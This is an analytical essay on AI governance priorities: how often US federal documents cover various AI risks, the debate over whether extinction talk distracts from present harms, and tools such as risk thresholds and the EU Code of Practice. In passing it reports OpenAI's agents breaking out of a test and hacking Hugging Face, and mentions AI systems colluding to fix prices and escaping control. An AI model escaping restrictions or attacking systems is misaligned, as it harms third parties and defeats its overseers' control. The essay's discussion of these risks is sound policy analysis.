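Risks that fit an existing area of law appear most often. Governments had rules on computer security and privacy long before they had any on AI, and officials drafting an AI bill can borrow their wording. Privacy appears in 184 documents and a lack of reliability in 261. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks without existing rules to borrow from are covered in less depth and less consistently.

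However, risks that fit a familiar legal category don't always get detailed treatment. For example, a document can order an agency to produce a plan for managing security flaws without giving criteria for judging the plan. Only 22% of the documents that mention system security set out explicit measures, and only 26% of those that mention privacy do. The figure is higher for weapons (43%), discrimination (43%) and toxic content (45%). Across the 23 risks that appear at all, the rank correlation between breadth and depth of coverage is about 0.4, so the risks that documents mention most often are only somewhat more likely to be covered in detail.

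Most of the social and economic risks score low on both measures. Increased inequality and worse jobs appear in 36 documents, environmental harm in 38, and the devaluation of human work and creativity in 16. The whole collection covers these risks and power centralisation in detail only a combined ten times. Hung and colleagues think this may be because such risks raise questions about who gains and who loses, which makes agreement difficult. They attribute the lack of coverage of multi-agent risks to novelty and technical difficulty.

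Concentrated power may get little coverage because of a nondecision, since large AI companies have good reason to avoid a debate about it. The count can't rule this out, but a more innocent explanation is that general law outside the collection covers some of the risk, as it does for finance. Competition, employment and environmental law all apply to AI companies without naming AI. Competition law might stop one company from buying all its rivals, but it wouldn't stop a government from using AI to stay in power, which the experts could also have had in mind.

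It is harder to find an older law that covers multi-agent risks. For example, when two companies' AI systems fix prices without anyone telling them to, it may be unclear who broke the law. The near silence about these risks in governance documents is therefore more likely to be a real gap than the silence about jobs or energy use. Officials may still have been right to wait until 2026, since few companies had many AI systems dealing with one another before then.

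The experts' estimates also changed when Saeri and colleagues asked them to assume practical safeguards, but the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with practical safeguards | Documents mentioning it | Documents treating it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 112 | 48 |
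| Environmental harm | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 36 | 7 |
| Power centralisation | 11% | 21 | 1 |

Each of the last three risks is mentioned in fewer than 6% of the documents. The experts expected safeguards to do much more about competitive dynamics, lowering their estimate from about 17% to 7%, and 251 documents mention that risk. Officials could reasonably write more about the problems they can fix. But the experts weren't told which safeguards to imagine, so their answers may not be comparable. One might have had safety tests in mind and another a tax on data centres. Only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, so that estimate deserves less confidence than the one for dangerous capabilities, in which 120 claimed expertise.

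### Comparing sectors instead of risks

Hung and colleagues checked whether the documents mention the sectors that AI threatens most. The experts in the Delphi study had rated 14 sectors from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable) for each risk. To calculate the gap in coverage, the researchers converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, finance's rating of 5 for fraud becomes 1, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80.

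To get one figure for each sector, they squared its 24 gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root. This gives large gaps extra weight. For example, two gaps of 0.4 would score 0.4, while gaps of 0.1 and 0.7 would score 0.5, although both pairs average 0.4.

A second version of the score also accounts for depth. It replaces the share of documents with √(share × adjusted depth), where adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. The 0.1 is included so that brief mentions still count. If 30% of the documents mentioning both fraud and finance treat them in detail, adjusted depth is 0.37. With a share of 0.20, the square root of 0.20 × 0.37 is about 0.27, and the gap is 0.73.

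When depth counted, finance and health care still had the two widest gaps. National security did worse than before, as did information, which includes publishing and telecommunications. Some gap is almost unavoidable, because a middling vulnerability rating of 3 becomes 0.5. A sector with that rating will show a gap unless at least half of the documents on that risk mention the sector, and few documents cover that many sectors. No document mentions AI welfare, the possible interests of AI systems, so every sector got the largest possible gap for that risk. Leaving AI welfare out hardly changed the order of the sectors.

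The confusion over definitions in the appendix may also mean that the most striking example of a neglected sector is a labelling mistake. If the documents that the model classified as fraud are really about weapons, it isn't surprising that only 20% of them mention banks. The general result for finance would probably still hold, because fewer than 30% of the documents in any broad group of risks mention the sector.

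The federal government's AI documents mostly cover its own work. National security appears in 415 of the documents and public administration in 392, and more than two-thirds of those set out measures in detail. Only 93 mention finance, 36 of them in detail. This is partly because a president can order federal agencies to test the AI they buy, while new duties for banks usually require a regulator to make a rule or Congress to pass a law. The government may be starting with its own departments because it can act quickly there, even if the experts think banks are in greater danger.

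### Experts don't follow their own severity ratings

If a mismatch between severity and attention shows poor judgement, the experts are guilty of it too. Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 to look at the whole list and pick up to three risks that most concerned them. Random choices would have given each risk at most 12.5% of the experts. The leading choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
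- power centralisation (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence (22.1%)
- the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

Competitive dynamics and false information, two of the five most severe risks, are missing from this list. Overreliance on AI ranks 8th for concern, 20th for severity, and 14th by the number of documents that mention it.

There may be good reasons for this mismatch. The top concerns include choices by people who work outside a risk's field and may know the risk mainly from the news. An expert may also care about a harm that the severity scale handled badly. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but not loneliness or forgetting how to think through a problem. Overreliance could cause a lot of both without reaching a high level on the scale.

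Power centralisation is near the top of both rankings but appears in only 21 documents, so its coverage is low for its rank whichever ranking is used. For overreliance, the result depends on the ranking. Weapons and dangerous capabilities are also near the top of both, but they appear fairly often in federal documents.

### Evidence from outside US federal law

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports almost the same pattern in the wider mapping project, which covers about 1,000 documents, including some from American states and other countries. System security, governance failure, reliability, privacy and transparency appear in the most documents. AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, power centralisation and environmental harm appear in the fewest.

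This agreement is weak confirmation, because most of the documents are the same. If 684 of 1,000 come from the US federal government, the other 316 would have to be very different to change the order. The collection is also mostly American documents in English, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against treating it as representative of the world.

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) compared 84 sets of principles from governments, companies and other organisations around the world. Transparency appeared in 73 and fairness in 68, but sustainability in only 14 and solidarity, which mostly concerned AI's effect on jobs, in six. The environment and work were therefore minor themes outside American law too. Fairness was far more prominent than in the federal documents, where about one in eight mentions discrimination. This is partly because a set of principles tries to cover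 everything, while a bill may deal with one agency or one kind of fraud. The comparison is limited because the paper counted principles rather than risks, and all the guidelines came before ChatGPT.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most important AI law outside the United States, covers several risks that federal documents rarely mention. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which, according to its preamble, include help with weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and discrimination. Developers of general-purpose models must also record how much energy their models use, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act applies in 27 countries, but a count of documents would give it no more weight than a section on flood-forecasting fellowships.

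The federal count also ends too early to include the FRONTIER Act or any official response to the summer 2026 incidents involving AI agents. A few new bills could noticeably change the figures for the rarest risks. For example, nine more documents on multi-agent risks would double the number that cover them, but that would still be less than 3% of the collection.

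## The dispute over which AI risks are the distraction

US federal documents on AI mention discrimination more than twice as often as misalignment, and people who study AI disagree about whether that gap is too wide or too narrow. One camp focuses on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, scams and surveillance. The other focuses on catastrophes it might cause, above all existential risk, which in this debate usually means human extinction. Each camp accuses the other of distracting governments from the real danger.

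### Two accusations

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms spread in 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called such talk a "ghost story" used to hijack attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. The computer scientist Deborah Raji said it distracted people from "tractable areas that we could start working on today". In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed existing harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software that manages workers.

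That June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* warned that stories about an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race for it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that these stories let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, makes a more philosophical case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI carries long-term risks but criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. A longtermist can multiply even a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future people and get a result that no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that the two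 camps can't have a real dialogue while one reasons this way. They add that extinction is a convenient worry for companies, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter to anyone if it causes extinction.

The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) describes such warnings as a bid for investment that draws attention away from real damage. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that interviewers accept insiders' estimates without asking where they came from.

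People in the other camp seldom deny that discrimination matters, but they argue that nobody could be compensated for human extinction, whereas a court can compensate someone who was refused a loan by a biased program. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers the Nature editorial with a rule from safety engineering: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. In 1986, seven people died on the space shuttle *Challenger* after managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could damage its seals. For a danger to eight billion people, Price suggests tolerating no more risk than a passenger takes on a commercial flight, which he puts at about a one in 10 million chance of a serious accident. By that standard, most of the burden of proof falls on people who dismiss the danger, because they must be almost certain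 that it doesn't exist.

This camp also thinks it is losing. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as speculative and moved away from it at the Paris summit in 2025. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* appeared in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the attack and doubted that another warning as clear would come before it was too late.

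### The argument both camps use

Whichever side makes it, the accusation has the same three premises:

1. Governments have a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI.
2. The rival issue takes attention that my issue would otherwise have had.
3. My issue is more consequential.

If the first two premises are true, each camp takes attention from the other, and the third premise determines which camp is doing harm. If either of the first two is false, neither camp is a distraction, even if it is misguided.

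Writers often defend the first premise by pointing out, as The Wire Science does, that "money and attention are finite", but AI's share of them isn't fixed. Suppose a congressional committee holds 40 hearings a year, three on present AI harms and one on AI catastrophe. If it holds five on each after a frightening incident, present harms fall from 75% of the AI hearings to 50%, but they get five hearings instead of three. The six extra AI hearings replace hearings on something else, perhaps broadband. A researcher who compared only the shares would wrongly report that catastrophe had crowded out present harms.

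### Worry and attention during the pandemic

The first premise resembles a theory in psychology called the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether this happened with concern about climate change.

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, respondents rated climate change as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked during lockdown which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

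Yet people were talking about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) reports that on Facebook in the United States, links about climate change fell from a median of 0.25% of all shared links to 0.05%. The number of climate links fell too, so the drop in share wasn't just the result of people sharing more pandemic news. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

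Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts.

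People can stay just as worried about a problem while paying it much less attention, and governance depends on attention. For example, governments postponed the 2020 UN climate summit in Glasgow by a year, although the British public was as concerned as ever. Travel restrictions were part of the reason, so distraction doesn't fully explain the delay, but no one could have predicted it from a survey of public concern.

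The pandemic is also an imperfect model for the AI dispute. COVID-19 and climate change are separate subjects with different specialists, whereas a news story about rogue AI agents might lead a reader to ask what else AI is doing.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this directly with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

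Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

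As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change in an earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
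|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they had registered. Without that adjustment, three or four results would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect. The third experiment was larger and asked each person to rate every outcome, instead of one chosen at random from each category, so its small rise deserves more weight. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

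This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses, at least for the few minutes the experiments lasted. But the experiments didn't test whether stories about extinction displace coverage of other harms. A newspaper editor who runs five stories about extinction may have no room for one about wrongful arrests, and readers who still care about such arrests would then not hear about the latest case.

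### From readers' concern to legislators' time

Stated concern is weak evidence about what legislators do. Survey respondents can rate every danger 10 out of 10, but legislators have limited time, and an afternoon spent on chatbots can't also be spent on hiring software. Spisak and colleagues point out that people may also claim to care about a subject because it sounds good. Even sincere public concern doesn't always reach the agenda. The EPA, for example, did little about chemical accidents, although the public ranked them third.

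In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the distraction complaint as it applies to policy. They break it into four claimed effects of extinction talk: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would detract from work on present harms.

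Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the alarm about AI and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they dominate policy in many industries, usually by playing down risks. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the complaint that extinction talk distracts from other AI risks, though they allow that it could do so to some extent.

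The paper's examples show that present harms still got attention, but they can't show how much more they would have got if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of its authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

The veto does little to support the opposite accusation, that present harms draw attention away from catastrophic risks. Newsom objected that the bill would burden California's companies and overlook dangerous smaller models. Signing the deepfake bills didn't prevent him from signing another, and in 2025 he approved a milder law on the most powerful models.

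Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a review that Grunewald posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. He looked for signs that present harms had received less attention since the risk of extinction from AI became major news that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Web searches for most present harms and the people who campaign on them held steady or rose. Searches about existential risk mostly had no effect on other searches that Grunewald could distinguish from zero, though they seemed to reduce searches for copyright and increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

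Funding data is harder to dismiss than search data. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so its annual support roughly quadrupled. Pointing the other way, three of the four risk discussions at the Bletchley summit were about catastrophe. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the catastrophe camp, considers each piece of evidence weak. He also wrote only months after the surge, and foundations often plan their grants further ahead than that.

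Müller and Spielkamp give an example that bears more directly on how legislators spend their time. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement could have shifted the office's work toward catastrophic risks. But it also added staff, so the office may have covered those risks without giving up anything else.

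Both camps may have lost more to opponents of AI regulation than to each other. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which covered both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, because he considered it a barrier to American AI. A moratorium Congress considered that summer would have blocked state laws on both. If officials are choosing between regulation and growth, campaigners gain nothing by silencing the other camp and may lose an ally.

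### Probabilities and values

The camps disagree most about the third premise, which concerns consequence, and better data could settle only part of that disagreement. In a hypothetical example, two programmes cost the same. One would certainly save 10,000 people from fatal errors by medical AI, and the other would slightly reduce the chance of human extinction. The table shows how many lives the second programme would save on average, first counting only the eight billion people alive now and then adding a trillion people who might live in the future.

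| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, present people only | Expected lives saved, including future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 1,008 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1,008,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 10,080,000 |

Whether or not future people count, the medical programme saves more lives if the reduction is one in a billion, and the extinction programme saves more if it is one in 100,000. People who disagree in either case are disagreeing about probability, not longtermism. The middle row is the only one where the answer depends on whether future people count, which is a question of values. That middle range would be wider if we assumed more future people.

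Some critics, such as Müller and Spielkamp, would reject the calculation. They believe that nobody may trade away a person's basic rights for benefits elsewhere, so for them a higher-scoring use of the money doesn't make a wrongful arrest acceptable. No experiment on AI could disprove this view. Others question whose harms the debate includes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from immediate issues. But it argues that a focus on immediate harms can also miss what people in poorer countries face.

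The probabilities are also in dispute. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such figures guesswork, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares them to late-night talk in a student dormitory, though both treat the underlying fears as worth considering. Müller and Spielkamp make the same objection more formally, arguing that a coin's probability comes from repeated tosses, while these figures come from asking people's opinions about something unprecedented.

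Price replies that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that doing nothing is also a choice under uncertainty. Nobody can show that a risk is below one in a billion without being able to put a number on it. But Price's rule covers when to take a danger seriously, not how much to spend on it. It also needs a minimum probability, as does the insurance argument of the EPA's advisers. Without one, any imagined disaster could stop any project, an objection known as Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities experts claim for AI are far from tiny. His case therefore still depends on how much we trust those experts.

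Doubting the motives of people who warn about AI risks can't replace estimating those risks. Big Technology argues that the warnings make terrible marketing, because they invite hearings and pauses just as AI companies need to grow and prepare to go public. Even if Jacobin is right that the warnings attract investment, a warning can be accurate whether it benefits or ruins the person who gives it.

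Evidence could still narrow the disagreement. Tests can measure how often AI agents break out of their restrictions and whether safeguards stop them, and audits can count how many people a biased system has harmed. Grunewald complains that campaigners on present harms seldom estimate the total damage and rely on a few vivid cases instead. Both camps would have to produce such estimates before anyone could compare their issues by expected harm.

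### Shared causes and shared remedies

Some people argue that we don't have to choose between the two kinds of risk because both have the same causes. Swoboda and colleagues examine one version of this view, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can become catastrophic only through familiar human failings, such as carelessness, greed or belief in hype. We already have reason to correct these failings, and doing so would also reduce the danger of catastrophe, so we wouldn't need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

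Swoboda and colleagues accept that correcting human failings would reduce many serious risks, but they don't think this makes it unnecessary to study AI takeover. We may need to study it to learn which failings matter most. And if every possible disaster counts as a human failure, the argument is true by definition and doesn't help a regulator decide what to do.

Müller and Spielkamp argue in the other direction, that present harms could lead to catastrophe. Violations of rights could weaken a democracy, which could then fail to coordinate with others, leaving governments unable to deal with an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible as a misaligned AI and complain that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They acknowledge that their suspicion of bias needs empirical research.

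It is easier to argue that the same remedies can address both present and future risks. Noema's 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warns about distraction, while Brauner and Chan take extinction seriously in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, but both pieces treat work on present problems as a way to reduce later ones. Price adds that early decisions about a technology can limit later choices. For example, an agency that investigates a chatbot's harmful medical advice today will already have inspectors and legal powers if an AI agent later attacks a hospital's computers.

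Some measures help with only one of the two kinds of risk. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might make a model fairer but do nothing about a system that escapes control. A rule that covers only the largest models has the opposite weakness, because it misses a small program that screens job applicants and can discriminate against thousands of people.

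How far a shared remedy can settle the dispute depends on how much each side gives up by accepting it. Suppose an audit of training data would reduce present harms by 10 units and catastrophic risk by 1, a containment test would do the reverse, and a general duty to report incidents would reduce each by 7. Someone who values a unit of each equally gets 11 from either specialised measure and 14 from the reporting duty. But someone who gives catastrophe more than twice the weight of present harms should prefer the containment test, and someone who gives it less than half should prefer the audit. If the reporting duty reduced each by 9.5 instead, only someone who weighted one kind of harm more than 17 times as heavily as the other should reject it, though a longtermist who counts trillions of future people might still do so.

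## Ways of setting priorities for AI governance

A remedy for misplaced attention has to suit its cause. Reserving an hour for a difficult subject won't help if a powerful company can keep it off the agenda, and an independent inspector can't report a harm that nobody knows how to measure. The table matches each of the four causes with a remedy, though most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

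| Cause | Remedy | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Triviality in committees | Reserved time, and named experts who prepare | Naming experts helped student groups share what they knew |
| Limited attention | Thresholds for action set in advance | One changed the terms on which OpenAI released a model, but soon after a serious incident |
| Nondecisions | Independent bodies that can raise unwelcome issues | They keep issues alive, but others can delay for decades |
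| Researchers' preference for tractable questions | Long grants that tolerate failure | Scientists with such grants wrote more highly cited papers |

### Experts, watchdogs and long grants

Reserving an hour for the reactor would have stopped Parkinson's committee from spending that time on the bicycle shed, but Mr Brickworth might still have kept quiet. An experiment published in 1995 suggests how to get him to speak. Garold Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum gave groups of three students a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of these clues when the experimenter announced which member knew most about each suspect. Telling each member privately didn't have the same effect. A chairman could do something similar by announcing that Mr Brickworth has checked the reactor estimate and will report on it. But the students had no careers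 or budgets at stake, so the method may work less well in a real committee.

An independent body can keep an expensive and unwelcome issue under discussion for decades, even if it can't force a decision. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, began recommending equipment that stops a train automatically when the driver makes a mistake after two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969. Congress made the equipment compulsory on many lines only in 2008, almost 40 years later, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people.

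An advisory body is harder to ignore when the government has a duty to reply to it. British ministers, for example, must respond to the Climate Change Committee's annual progress reports. They can still reject its advice, but they have to do so publicly, which makes the rejection an explicit decision.

Funders can encourage work on harder questions by changing what they reward. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure. Those scientists wrote highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary government grants, and they moved into new topics more often. But the institute may just be good at spotting talent, and citations don't measure importance. A funder studying how chatbots affect people over five years would also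 have to get records from the companies that hold them.

### Thresholds and who sets them

A threshold set in advance commits an institution to act when a measurement reaches a certain level, without waiting for a disaster. It also saves time, because Congress could write one law covering every model that reaches the threshold, and it can't write a new law for each model. Hung and colleagues found that some federal measures took up to 664 days from proposal to enactment, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

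The European Union has a detailed system of this kind in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the work of groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, they must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
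- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each of these, a company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. It can go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable after allowing a margin for error. Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it can complete half of a set of difficult hacking tasks. If the tests might understate the model's ability by ten percentage points, the company should act when the model scores 40%.

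The estimated date helps in setting an agenda, because staff have to plan for a danger before it exists. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies must fix the acceptable level of risk in advance. But they choose that level themselves, so two companies could choose very different levels for the same danger. The EU's AI Office sees their frameworks and can at least compare them.

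California's law of September 2025 also lets companies set their own risk thresholds. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and review it every year. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois then passed their own frontier-AI laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

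Reporting duties keep officials informed about AI even when newspapers have stopped covering it, and they also determine what officials are told. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A hiring program that unfairly rejects 100,000 people over five years would not qualify, however much harm it did.

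### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their thresholds

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Given suitable tools, Astra could find weaknesses that defenders didn't know about and work out how to break into many well-secured systems without a person directing every step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

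OpenAI released the model two days later, though the threshold changed the terms of the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited access to its strongest hacking tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while tasks run by software connected directly to the model would be stopped.

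It is hard to say how much of this caution came from the threshold. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later. It then paused training new models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and isolated its tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and Astra's possible abilities as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. If a company held back a profitable model when there had been no recent incident, that would be better evidence that thresholds work without a disaster.

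In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models. It removed this pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the new version did not commit it to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Even if that is true, the new commitment is weakest when competition is most intense, which is also when companies are most tempted to release unsafe systems.

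The two companies differ less than this contrast suggests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic can still pause without a pledge. The commitments also differed in how much a company had to give up, since restricting some of a model's uses is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that companies are more likely to keep a voluntary threshold when obeying it requires little sacrifice. A law that binds every competitor would reduce this problem within one country, but not between countries.

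### Muddling through

Some people doubt that governments should rank risks at all. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't agree on all their values, list every option and predict the effects of each. He wrote that they instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, try one and correct their mistakes. This approach is called incrementalism.

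Incrementalism offers a defence of work on small issues, which can give a regulator the inspectors and legal powers that a larger danger would require. The agency that investigates chatbots' medical advice is an example. A regulator that spent the same time ranking catastrophes might have a better list of priorities but no staff able to act on it.

Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in 1964 that small steps work only when existing policies are reasonably satisfactory and problems don't change much. AI is changing quickly, and nobody can correct a mistake that has killed a million people. Skills learned on small issues also have to carry over to larger ones, and years of checking whether chatbots display the right warning label might teach a regulator very little about containing an AI agent. Officials who defend work on a small issue as practice should therefore say which skill or legal power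 it will give them, and what larger problem they expect to use it on.

### Rankings that look too exact

Expert rankings can also seem more precise than they are. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe at 18.0% from power centralisation (95% interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and 12.8% from false information (8.9% to 18.1%). The intervals overlap, and they show only how much the averages might have varied with a different set of experts. If the whole field is too pessimistic, the true figures could lie outside both. Saeri and colleagues add that small changes in their definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

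False precision is a good reason not to treat the eighth risk on a list as more important than the ninth, but it isn't a reason to abandon ranking, because every budget implies a ranking even if nobody writes it down. A government that spends $9 million on one risk and $1 million on another has made a judgement, and critics can challenge it more easily if they know the reasons. Officials could avoid most of the false precision by sorting risks into a few broad groups and checking whether a decision changes when they move a risk they are unsure how to classify to another group.

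### Lists that outlast their reasons

Once a list of risks is in a law or code, companies hire staff and build tests for the items on it. Those staff then have reasons to keep the list as it is. In 2030, it could be hard to get the same staffing and testing for a danger that nobody thought of in 2025.

The EU's code partly allows for this, because companies must also look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. They must define measurable tiers for the four named risks, but can use other criteria for an unnamed risk if tiers wouldn't suit it. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised an earlier draft for leaving companies considerable discretion over election manipulation, and noted that privacy and surveillance were among the "other" risks they had to consider.

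Companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after they put a model on the market, and sooner if a serious incident exposes a weakness. These reviews cover the companies' own procedures, not the EU's choice of four risks. An independent panel could review that choice each year and publish its reasons for adding, keeping or removing each risk. Too many changes would make it hard for companies to build reliable tests, so the panel might let them investigate a new risk for a year before requiring thresholds for it.

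### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Lindblom thought people could agree on a policy even when they disagreed about its purpose. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply a similar idea to the dispute between people who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about catastrophe. They borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who urgently need to solve a practical problem set aside a theoretical dispute they can't settle soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples.

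They propose four areas in which the camps could cooperate:

- norms for publishing research that others might misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation
- protection of citizens' political independence from systems that shape what they see and believe

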